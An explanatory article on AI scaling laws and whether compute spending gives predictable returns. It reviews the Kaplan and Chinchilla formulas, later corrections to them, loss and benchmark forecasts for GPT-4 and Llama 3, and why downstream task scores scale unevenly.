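# Does Spending on AI Compute Yield Predictable Returns? Scaling Laws and the Limits of Money

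## What it means for AI spending to have predictable returns

Companies that develop large AI models spend heavily on compute, the calculation used to train and run them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023, according to *AI scaling*, a running collection of industry data from the research group Epoch AI. The main technical reason to expect such spending to pay off is scaling laws, which are formulas, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relate a model's performance to its size, training data or compute. Where a formula holds, a developer can train a handful of small models, draw a curve through the results, and forecast how well a far larger model will do before paying for it.

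However, the best-established formulas forecast how well a model predicts text, which hardly any customers pay for. They want working code and correct answers, and investors hope for revenue.

### From money to revenue

AI spending turns into revenue in several steps. A developer buys or rents chips, pays for the electricity to run them, and hires staff to keep thousands of chips working on one job. The chips supply compute, and using it for training lowers the model's training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. A model with a lower loss tends to do better at tasks people care about, such as answering questions or writing code. People and firms pay to use a model that does those tasks well, and the developer can put the revenue into more chips.

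In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, describes the same loop. She reports that OpenAI's compute, measured in gigawatts of power, grew about 9.5-fold from 2023 to 2025 while its annualised revenue grew about tenfold, and she presents the growth in compute as the cause. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written a series of essays on scaling, accepts the figures but thinks it more likely that growing revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could afford. He does not believe that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. The figures cannot show which explanation is right, because two quantities that both triple every year would rise together whichever one caused the other to grow.

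Any of the steps can fail even if the others work. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post by someone who trains models, lists what has to keep working at the larger size for extra compute to lower the loss at all: the training objective, the data, the design of the model, the procedure that adjusts it, and the infrastructure, which is now often the hardest part. The post also describes how lowering the loss can become less useful for improving performance on tasks. Internet text contains some mathematics and code, so a weak model that gets better at predicting all of it gets better at mathematics too. For a strong model, getting better at predicting internet text brings very little progress on new mathematical problems. Finally, a better model may earn less than its developer hoped because rivals have a similar one and cut their prices.

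Most of the evidence for predictability concerns how compute affects loss. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* says that clear laws exist only for how loss on a fixed kind of text depends on the model's size and the amount of that text used in training. It adds that people in the industry have since used "scaling" more broadly to include data quality, later stages of training and the time a model spends reasoning. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a policy paper, had already warned that loss was an unreliable predictor of performance on individual tasks.

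In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) distinguish a weak and a strong reading of the hypothesis. The weak reading holds that a model's error rate falls by a regular formula as compute grows, a claim that an experiment could refute. The strong reading holds that new cognitive abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin argue that no experiment could refute the strong reading, because it doesn't predict exactly which abilities will appear or when. This is a problem for anyone financing a model, since customers pay for the abilities.

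### How developers count compute

The unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, which the computer combines with numbers representing text through multiplication and addition. The text consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training, the computer compares the model's prediction of each next token with the actual token and slightly adjusts the parameters to make the actual token more probable. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual token, averaged over the text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 3 means the model typically gives the actual token a probability of about 1 in 20, and a loss of 2 means about 1 in 7.

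A simple rule connects these quantities. If N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in FLOP, then

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), the OpenAI paper that set off much of the interest in scaling. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, or about 2N operations in total. A second pass, backwards through the model, works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. That gives 6N operations per token, and 6ND for the whole training text. The rule leaves out some smaller amounts of computation, including part of the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another. Kaplan and colleagues could neglect that part because their models were large compared with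 the passages they processed at one time, but the approximation gets worse as passages get longer.

Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of text requires about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations per second would need 139 days. A thousand such machines would need a little over three hours if they lost no time to coordination.

The same budget can train quite different models, because the compute required depends only on the product of N and D. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example in its textbook of a developer choosing between training a 20-billion-parameter model on 40% of its data and a 200-billion-parameter model on 4%. Both options use the same compute. Doubling both model size and data would quadruple it. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* compares model size to a telescope's aperture and the amount of data to its exposure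 time, since a longer exposure can partly make up for a smaller aperture.

Training on a large body of text in this way is called pretraining, and for some years most discussion of scaling covered only this stage. Developers now also spend compute on reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a person or program scores the attempts, and further training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. They also spend it on inference, which means running the finished model. Inference needs only the forward pass, about 2N operations per token, so it has used as much compute as pretraining once the model has processed three times as many tokens for users as it saw in pretraining. A developer pays for pretraining and RL once per model, but pays for inference every time someone asks a question, and pays more when the model reasons at length before answering. Ord suggests that developers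 should divide their compute according to how much each use improves capability per doubling, and guesses that this would give a ratio of 3:1:2 between pretraining, RL and inference.

### A return can be predictable and still shrink

People who argue about returns to AI spending tend to conflate three questions: whether anyone can forecast the return, how much the next dollar adds, and whether that addition is worth its cost. To separate them, suppose a firm has spent $1 million on a system that makes 100 mistakes a day, and every tenfold increase in total spending cuts the mistakes by exactly 20%.

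| Total spending | Mistakes per day | Mistakes removed by this step | Cost per mistake removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 100 | – | – |
| $10 million | 80 | 20 | $450,000 |
| $100 million | 64 | 16 | $5.6 million |
| $1 billion | 51.2 | 12.8 | $70 million |

The firm can forecast every row exactly, but removing a mistake costs 12.5 times as much at each step as at the step before.

The table doesn't show whether the firm should keep spending, because that depends on how much the mistakes cost its customers. If removing one mistake is worth $10 million to the firm, the step to $100 million pays for itself, but the step to $1 billion costs another $900 million and brings in only $128 million. But the customers might also have a job they would pay the firm $2 billion to do, though only once mistakes fall below 55 a day. The last step would then be the best investment, even though it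 removes the fewest mistakes.

Developers accept this test in principle. Friar writes in *The work now within reach* that OpenAI judges an investment partly by whether its returns justify the capital. Those returns might improve over time because, as OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) argues, more work becomes worth doing with useful intelligence as it gets cheaper.

Charts of scaling laws show the forecast clearly but make the diminishing returns easy to miss. On ordinary axes, the mistakes in the table fall steeply and then flatten out. On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap from 1 to 10 is as wide as the gap from 10 to 100. When both axes are logarithmic, the same four points lie on a straight line. This is true of any power law, a relation in which multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed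 factor. The slope of the line is the exponent, here about −0.1. Each tenfold step to the right costs ten times as much as the one before it, even though the straight line looks like undiminished progress. For comparison, Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.05 for compute, which means that ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%.

Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) warns that plotting software often crops and stretches the axes until the line runs from one corner to the other, so the apparent steepness means nothing and readers have to look at the numbers. Some charts also use a logarithmic axis only for compute. On those charts, a straight line means that each equal gain in score requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

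The phrase "diminishing returns" is therefore ambiguous. A one-line note titled *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* argues that when people use the phrase about scaling, they mean results worse than the known power laws predict. But those laws already predict that returns will shrink with scale. Someone who announces diminishing returns may be describing the expected curve or claiming that results have fallen below it, and these claims require different evidence.

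### Where opinion divides

The case for scale is older than large language models. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit computation outperform, by a large margin, methods that build in human knowledge. The program that defeated the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode a human understanding of the game. Search and learning from self-play prevailed in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract, and in computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed ways of finding edges and shapes. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because building in knowledge always helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but eventually stops producing gains and hinders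 further progress.

Sutton's explanation is that researchers work as if the available computation were fixed, even though its price keeps falling. People who cite him to defend a large budget sometimes overlook this premise. He argued for methods that can use compute once it becomes cheap, which doesn't imply that buying a hundred times more at today's price is worthwhile.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes scaling laws as a way of quantifying Sutton's lesson. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depended strongly on scale and only weakly on a model's shape. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had little effect. They expected loss to keep falling as models grew, but noted that the curve must flatten before it reaches zero. New ideas still matter in this view, since better model designs and training methods can get better results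 from the same compute.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, thinks the returns are running out. In *CONFIRMED*, he defines scaling as adding data and compute without fundamentally changing the architecture. In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) repeats two objections he first made in 2022. The first is that predicting words is not the same as comprehension, so the quantity that scales may be the wrong one. The second is that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law, the long trend in chip production, arguably did. He allows that scale may be part of the solution but thinks reliable AI will need new ideas. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) focuses instead on money, arguing that even if the models are improving, they may not improve fast enough to justify the investment.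 One could accept this objection and still believe that every scaling law will hold for another decade.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker also doubts that bigger is always better, a question she took up in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). According to DAIR.AI Academy's summary, her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* treats the relation between training compute and performance as uncertain and fast-changing, and credits much recent progress to techniques that add little training compute. But Hooker expects further gains from inference compute, synthetic data and better ways for people to work with the models. So her doubts are mostly about ever-larger training runs, whereas Marcus also doubts that more inference compute will rescue the approach.

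Ord argues that scaling works but that its price rises too fast. He calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling", and he is neutral on whether they will continue to hold, because his argument does not depend on their failing. The gains have been steady, but they have come from exponential growth in inputs, which no one can sustain forever. In Tremlett and Ord's thread, he guesses that scaling will become about half as important to AI progress as it has been since 2020, with an appreciable slowdown from 2027, unless someone finds a new way to turn compute into capability.

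These arguments don't imply that the spending is a mistake. Forethought's essay allows that revenue might rise much faster than technical measures of quality. If revenue rose faster than the cost of compute, each extra dollar spent would earn more than the last, and we would expect a few companies to each invest as much as they could.

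## How training loss falls with compute

To make a scaling law, researchers train many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text. At each compute budget, they keep only the model with the lowest loss. They then fit a curve through these results and extend it to larger budgets.

Kaplan and colleagues trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Doubling the number of parameters lowered the loss by about 5%, provided the model had enough text to learn from. The gains shrank when they increased only the size of the model or only the amount of text. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to decide how to divide it between the two, and the division that gives the lowest loss is called compute-optimal.

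Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to split compute between model size and training text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), using more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. In one of their three methods, they fixed nine compute budgets, the largest of them 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and trained models of many sizes at each. They gave larger models less text so that every run at a given budget used the same compute. Loss was high for models that were too small and for models that were too large for the little text they saw, and it was lowest at a size in between. The researchers fitted a power law to the nine best sizes to forecast the best size for larger budgets.

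The three methods implied that the best model for the compute budget of Gopher, DeepMind's largest model at the time, would have had 40 to 70 billion parameters. Gopher had 280 billion. This was a long extrapolation, because Gopher's budget was almost 200 times the largest of the nine budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues tested it by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with about the same compute as Gopher and more than four times as much text. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a standard collection of test texts. It also answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam questions, against 60.0% for Gopher. Some of the improvement may have come from a better procedure for adjusting Chinchilla's parameters, and DeepMind had only these two comparable runs at that scale.

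### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a single formula to the results of all their runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, as before. E is the floor, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The other two terms make up the reducible loss. A/N^α is the part due to the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the part due to the limited amount of training text. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

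With these values, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss, and its limited training text adds about 0.25. For Chinchilla, the figures are 0.08 and 0.16. Making the model smaller raised the loss by 0.03, but the extra text lowered it by 0.09.

The formula also gives the rate at which loss falls with compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, a developer who makes the model 1% larger has to train it on about 1% less text. The size term then shrinks by about α percent and the data term grows by about β percent. At the best division of the budget, these two changes cancel:

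α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

So N^α and D^β have to grow in proportion to each other. Combining this with N × D = C/6 gives the best model size and the best amount of text for any budget:

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

Substituting the first of these into A/N^α shows that the size term falls as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). The data term stays in a fixed ratio to the size term, so it falls at the same rate, and so does their sum:

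L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

If α and β were equal, γ would be half their shared value, because the developer has to split each increase in compute between a larger model and more text. The published values give γ = 0.154, so halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times as much compute (2^(1/γ)).

### What it costs to halve the loss

The figure of 90 depends on coefficients that turned out to be wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the formula. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a published chart, reading each run's size and compute from its dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. Their fit gave E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which makes γ 0.178, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute.

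One of the DeepMind paper's lead authors confirmed that the program fitting the coefficients had stopped searching too early because it averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up. The paper's range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was suspiciously narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such a range would have required about 600,000 training runs. The paper also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens.

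The mistake had little effect on Chinchilla itself. The faulty coefficients implied a ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, but DeepMind followed its other two methods and used 20. The corrected fit also gives about 20. However, other researchers had already used the published formula, for example to work out how to divide compute between training and inference.

In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to their own training runs and found an exponent of about 0.1. The table compares the estimates.

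| Fit | Loss that it describes | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve that loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | total | 0.050 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Porian and colleagues | above the floor | about 0.1 | about 1,000 times |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | above the floor | 0.154 | about 90 times |
| The same, without rounding | above the floor | 0.155 | about 88 times |
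| Besiroglu and colleagues | above the floor | 0.178 | about 49 times |

These exponents differ so much because they measure different things. Kaplan and colleagues fitted a curve with no floor, so their exponent describes the whole loss, including the part that no amount of compute can remove. The floor also varies among the fits that include one. With a lower floor, more of the loss counts as reducible, and that larger amount appears to fall proportionally more slowly as compute grows. The same data can often support either a low floor with a small exponent or a high floor with a larger one.

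Total loss can therefore be higher even when each halving of reducible loss takes less compute. Under the corrected coefficients, each halving takes roughly half as much compute as under the published ones, but the forecast total loss at 100 times Chinchilla's compute is about 1.89 instead of 1.81. The forecast is higher because less of the loss is reducible. At Chinchilla's budget, a compute-optimal model has about 0.16 of reducible loss according to the corrected coefficients, compared with about 0.24 according to the published ones.

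Because of the floor, each tenfold increase in compute also cuts the total loss by a smaller percentage as models improve. In the law without a floor, ten times the compute always cuts the total loss by 11%. In the corrected formula, the cut is less than 3% starting from Chinchilla's budget. That percentage is a poor guide to how much better the model would be at useful work, since small differences in loss can accompany large differences in performance on some tasks.

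### Why the two laws gave different advice

In 2021, the advice from Kaplan and colleagues for using ten times the compute was to make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. The best model size grew as C^0.73 in the older law and as C^0.50 in the newer one, where C is compute.

The older advice influenced several expensive models. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter, and Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, on about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should have been trained on around 4 trillion tokens.

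The formula gives a rough estimate of how much compute Gopher wasted. A compute-optimal model could have reached the same loss with about half the compute according to the corrected coefficients, or about a quarter according to the published ones. It would also have been cheaper to run.

For that reason, many developers now train models that are smaller still. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for reaching the lowest loss on a fixed training budget. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer to train a small model on far more text, accepting a somewhat higher loss for cheaper inference.

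Hoffmann and colleagues thought the older study had gone wrong because of how it set the learning rate, which controls how much training adjusts the parameters at each step. Developers usually lower this rate gradually towards the end of training. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their models, so a model that stopped early never reached the stage of small adjustments and looked worse than it should have.

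Porian and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated the older study and then corrected its choices one by one. The table shows the exponent for the best model size after each change, for models trained on a large collection of web text.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 study | 0.84 |
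| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Lowering the learning rate on a schedule suited to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the training settings for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.50 |

The imitation gave an exponent of 0.84, higher than Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, because they had adjusted their result for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. Their unadjusted exponent was 0.88.

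The last layer turns the model's internal numbers into a probability for each possible next token. Leaving this layer out of the compute count understates the total by about 10% for a large model and about 90% for a very small one. This uneven error makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

The warm-up is the start of training, when the learning rate rises from zero. In the older study it lasted about 1.6 billion tokens regardless of the model's size. Small models needed extra text to get through it, so the study overestimated how much text small budgets required and underestimated how quickly that requirement would grow as budgets increased.

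Lowering the learning rate, which was DeepMind's explanation, changed the exponent only slightly. Porian and colleagues reproduced the newer law without it.

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. The older study's parameter counts left out the embedding parameters, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary. These make up about half of a model with 20 million parameters but a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models in the older study's size range, counted parameters as that study had, and obtained exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and found an exponent of 0.74 when they excluded embeddings from the count and 0.49 when they included them.

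Their simulation also accounts for most of the difference in how fast loss falls. When they fitted a curve without a floor to the simulated losses, the exponent dropped from 0.155–0.178 to about 0.07, close to the 0.057 they take from the older study.

All of these mistakes matter much less in large models, because the last layer becomes a tiny share of the total and any fixed warm-up eventually becomes short compared with the rest of training. Kaplan and colleagues' curve fitted their own small models very well, and developers could not tell from the fit that it would be a poor guide for models a hundred times larger.

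### Forecasts of much larger runs

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes fitting a power law with a floor to smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the final loss was very close to it. OpenAI measured the loss on its own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data.

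This is strong evidence that a developer that keeps its methods constant can forecast loss over a very wide range of compute. But OpenAI did not publish the model's size or its training compute, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation. There may also be unreported failed forecasts, since companies have little reason to publicise them.

The AI researcher Sam Bowman, quoted in Willison (2023), calls such forecasts a powerful tool for driving investment, because they let a team propose a training run costing many millions of dollars with reasonable confidence that it will produce something of economic value. GPT-4's loss forecast supports only part of this claim. It shows that OpenAI knew in advance how well the model would predict code, but economic value depends on much else.

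Smaller studies have made similar checks. Porian and colleagues used their law to choose the size and settings of one more model, then trained it with about three times their largest previous compute budget. Its loss matched the predicted curve. The forecast worked only for the experiments in which they had tuned the training settings for each model size. In the others, a curve that levels off at a minimum loss extrapolated poorly.

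Hoffmann and colleagues found that training loss does not fall in a perfectly straight line with compute, even on logarithmic axes. When they fitted separate lines to the lowest, middle and highest thirds of their compute budgets, the three lines gave different predictions at large scale. They did not account for this curvature in their main forecasts, and they warned that the best model for a very large budget might be even smaller than they had predicted.

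### How small errors spoil a forecast

Training settings such as learning rate and batch size are called hyperparameters, and developers have to find good values by trial and error. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how much this search matters. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then checked the forecasts on larger models with up to 268 million parameters.

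No scaling law was visible when only 4 random combinations of settings were tried at each model size, and 16 were still too few to estimate one reliably. The law was clear but imprecise with 64, and an accurate estimate required 256.

Small models need so many attempts because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smallest models and about a 73% chance at 134 million parameters. Poor tuning could make a forecast too optimistic as well as noisy. If only the small models are badly tuned, loss appears to fall faster with size than it does, and the extended curve predicts too low a loss for larger models.

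The search is practical because small runs use little compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of model size, so one run with a billion parameters uses more compute than 60,000 runs with 4 million.

A survey by Li and colleagues (2025), summarised by Lourie and colleagues, found that many published scaling laws were hard to reproduce and that laws based on models of 100 million parameters or fewer were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues attribute much of this to poor tuning. Their own results partly support that explanation, since they obtained accurate laws from very small models. But their largest test model was only about eight times the size of the largest one they used for fitting, and developers planning a frontier model need to extrapolate much further.

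They also found that long extrapolations remain unreliable even with tuning. They fitted a law to each of several independent samples of 128 runs. The curves agreed closely over the range of the data but diverged beyond it, mainly because the estimates of the floor varied so much. Small models have losses far above the floor, so their results contain little information about where it lies.

Assumptions about the floor can change a practical decision. Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of arranging a model's normalisation layers, which keep its internal numbers within a reasonable range. The design that did worse in their experiments appeared to overtake the other at larger sizes when they let each design have its own floor, but not when they assumed a common floor. A company that used the extended curves to choose between the designs would be relying on an uncertain guess about the floor.

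Lourie and colleagues found that how they counted parameters made little difference, although Pearce and Song had blamed the older study's mistake largely on counting. The findings are compatible because Lourie and colleagues tested whether a law predicted the loss well, while Pearce and Song tested whether it gave the right model size. The 2020 law did well on the first test and badly on the second.

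The choice of formula is another source of error. The Chinchilla formula adds the separate effects of model size and amount of training text. *Skaling* (2026) compares it with a newer formula in which the two interact. With both fitted to one full set of runs, the newer formula had about half the error within the range of the data, but the formulas were almost equally accurate far outside it. With both fitted to a smaller, L-shaped selection of the same runs, the Chinchilla formula's errors far outside the range were about six times as large as the newer formula's. So a team that can afford only a few runs may depend heavily on choosing the right formula.

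### Why loss might follow a power law

Researchers don't agree on why loss falls in this regular way. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the question unresolved for the kind of loss that language models use.

In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, Liu offers one explanation based on how models store information. A model has to represent many more features of text than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. In Liu's theory, the loss from this interference falls in inverse proportion to the model's width, because a wider model has more dimensions. Another part of the loss falls at a predictable rate as layers are added, because the layers average out errors.

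Other theorists have tried to explain the best division of compute between model size and training text. According to Porian and colleagues, two groups working with simplified models derived an exponent of 0.5, matching the Chinchilla law. The agreement is encouraging, but the simplified models leave out most of what happens in a real training run.

Without an accepted theory, no one can calculate in advance where a scaling law will stop holding. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating such a law as a local description of the experiments behind it, because different experiments produce different slopes.

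A theory might also show how much room remains for improvement. Hoffmann and colleagues noted that mathematical results for simpler systems suggest values of about 0.5 for both α and β, well above the values they measured. If a new training method raised both to 0.5, γ would be 0.25, and halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the compute, instead of the 49 times implied by the corrected Chinchilla fit.

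## Whether lower loss predicts better performance on tasks

A developer that can forecast a model's loss still has to predict what the model will be able to do. Developers usually forecast the loss from compute, then convert it into a forecast test score using a curve fitted to the losses and scores of existing models. Researchers call this a downstream scaling law, because the tests come after pretraining. Some use the loss on general text, and others use the loss on the test's correct answers, which is closer to what the test measures.

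### Why scores follow an S-curve

A weak model guesses, so on a test with four options per question it scores about 25%, and a slightly lower loss doesn't help. A very strong model already gets almost everything right, so a lower loss can't add much. The score rises only in between. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) give the formula that researchers often use for this shape, the logistic function:

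score = b + a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

L is the loss, b is the score from guessing, and a is the difference between b and the highest possible score. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two. The steepness k is negative because scores rise as loss falls. To estimate L₀, a developer needs some small models that already score above b. If they all score about b, their results fit a curve that is about to rise just as well as one that stays flat for another thousandfold increase in compute.

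The rise is steepest on tasks that need many correct tokens in a row. Suppose ten times the compute always halves the share of tokens a model gets wrong, and one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong.

| Relative compute | Tokens correct | 5-token answers correct | 50-token answers correct | Negative logarithm of the previous column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 33% | 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 10 | 90% | 59% | 0.5% | 5.3 |
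| 100 | 95% | 77% | 8% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 97.5% | 88% | 28% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 98.75% | 94% | 53% | 0.6 |
| 100,000 | 99.4% | 97% | 73% | 0.3 |

In this example, accuracy per token improves gradually, by less at every step. But a developer who had trained only the two smallest models would see long answers fail at least 99.5% of the time and might give up on the task, even though a model with 1,000 times the compute of the larger of the two would get it right more than half the time. Real models follow this pattern less neatly, because their mistakes aren't independent and they can sometimes recover from a wrong token.

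The logarithm of the success rate, shown in the last column, roughly halves at every step. A developer can therefore get around the problem by extrapolating the logarithm and converting the result back into a success rate. But the success rate is hard to measure for small models. The smallest model in the table succeeds about once in 70,000 attempts, so the developer would have to sample hundreds of thousands of answers to get a usable estimate.

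The steep part of the curve also magnifies errors in the loss forecast. If the model got 97% of tokens right instead of 97.5%, it would get 22% of the long answers right instead of 28%. The losses predicted by the published and corrected Chinchilla formulas differ by 0.08 at 100 times Chinchilla's compute. That gap could change the predicted score a lot for a task on the steep part of its curve and very little for one on the flat part.

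### The forecasts for GPT-4 and Llama 3

OpenAI used the logarithm in 2023 to forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of problems that ask for a short Python function. It skipped the loss and went straight from compute to the success rate:

−(average of log(pass rate)) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, C is compute, and α and k are constants. OpenAI fitted the formula to models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and recorded its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. In its report, OpenAI shows the results for the third-easiest group and calls the predictions very accurate, but doesn't give a number for the error. The predictions were almost as accurate for the other groups, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one.

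The method works only on problems that every small model in the fit solves at least once, given enough attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. So OpenAI forecast how much more reliably GPT-4 would solve problems that smaller models could already solve occasionally. The result provides little evidence about problems that no smaller model can solve.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a forecast of the largest Llama 3 model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The model has 405 billion parameters and used 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in pretraining. Meta first extrapolated the loss on the correct answers over about four orders of magnitude of compute, then converted it into accuracy with an S-curve. The paper reports that the forecast only slightly underestimated the model's score, but gives no figure for the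 error.

This extrapolation is longer than OpenAI's, but it was easier than it looks. Meta fitted the S-curve partly to its older Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute, so only the loss forecast had to extrapolate over the full range of compute. The new model was also near the top of the curve. After further training, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 94.8% on ARC Challenge and the largest one scored 96.9%. With so little room for the score to rise, even a poor loss forecast could have given a good score forecast.

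Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested a formula like OpenAI's, with an added floor, on Pythia, a family of eight publicly downloadable models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They gave each saved version 128 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems. They then held out the result of the model that used the most compute and forecast it from models that used less. On GSM8K, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included a model trained with at least about a hundredth of the target's compute. The error then levelled off at around 10% of the quantity being forecast, the negative logarithm of the pass rate.

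A factor of 100 is a tenth of what OpenAI's forecast covered. OpenAI designed its training methods to behave consistently across scales and chose problems on which it could measure small models well, which may explain the difference. But OpenAI reported on one model, and Schaeffer and colleagues examined one family of models, so neither result shows how far forecasts can typically extend.

The Pythia fits also show that a formula can be badly wrong beyond the data it was fitted to. With one attempt per problem, the compute formula had a floor of about 2, which implies that no amount of pretraining would raise the pass rate on GSM8K above about 14%. A second formula, which treats model size and training text separately, matched the same results more closely, but its floor of 3.87 implies a maximum pass rate of about 2%. Meta's smallest Llama 3 model scored 84.5% on GSM8K. It had different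 training data, was trained further after pretraining, and could write out its reasoning, and a fit to Pythia could not account for any of these differences.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a steadier relation between the pass rate and the probability that a model assigns to a written-out correct solution. The constants in that relation barely changed even when they fitted it to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target. But its forecasts were about as accurate overall as those of the other two formulas. To use the relation before training, a developer would also need to forecast the probability that the large model will assign to those solutions.

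### How often tasks follow a smooth curve

The forecasts by OpenAI and Meta cover two tests that the companies chose themselves. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed data on a broader sample of 46 tasks from an earlier study, *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), by Samir Gadre and others. Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable if its score closely followed a simple formula, such as a straight line after an exponential transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. They sorted the other 28 into five groups.

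| Type of scaling | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Predictable (18 tasks) | It improves along a smooth curve |
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | It shows no clear relation to loss |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, then rises steeply |

The two papers describe different things, although their titles seem to contradict each other. Gadre's team forecast average performance over a set of 17 tasks. An average can be smooth even if its components aren't, because one task's unexpected gain offsets another's unexpected loss. A developer that wants a generally better model can rely on the average, but a firm can't use it to predict whether the next model will be able to do its bookkeeping.

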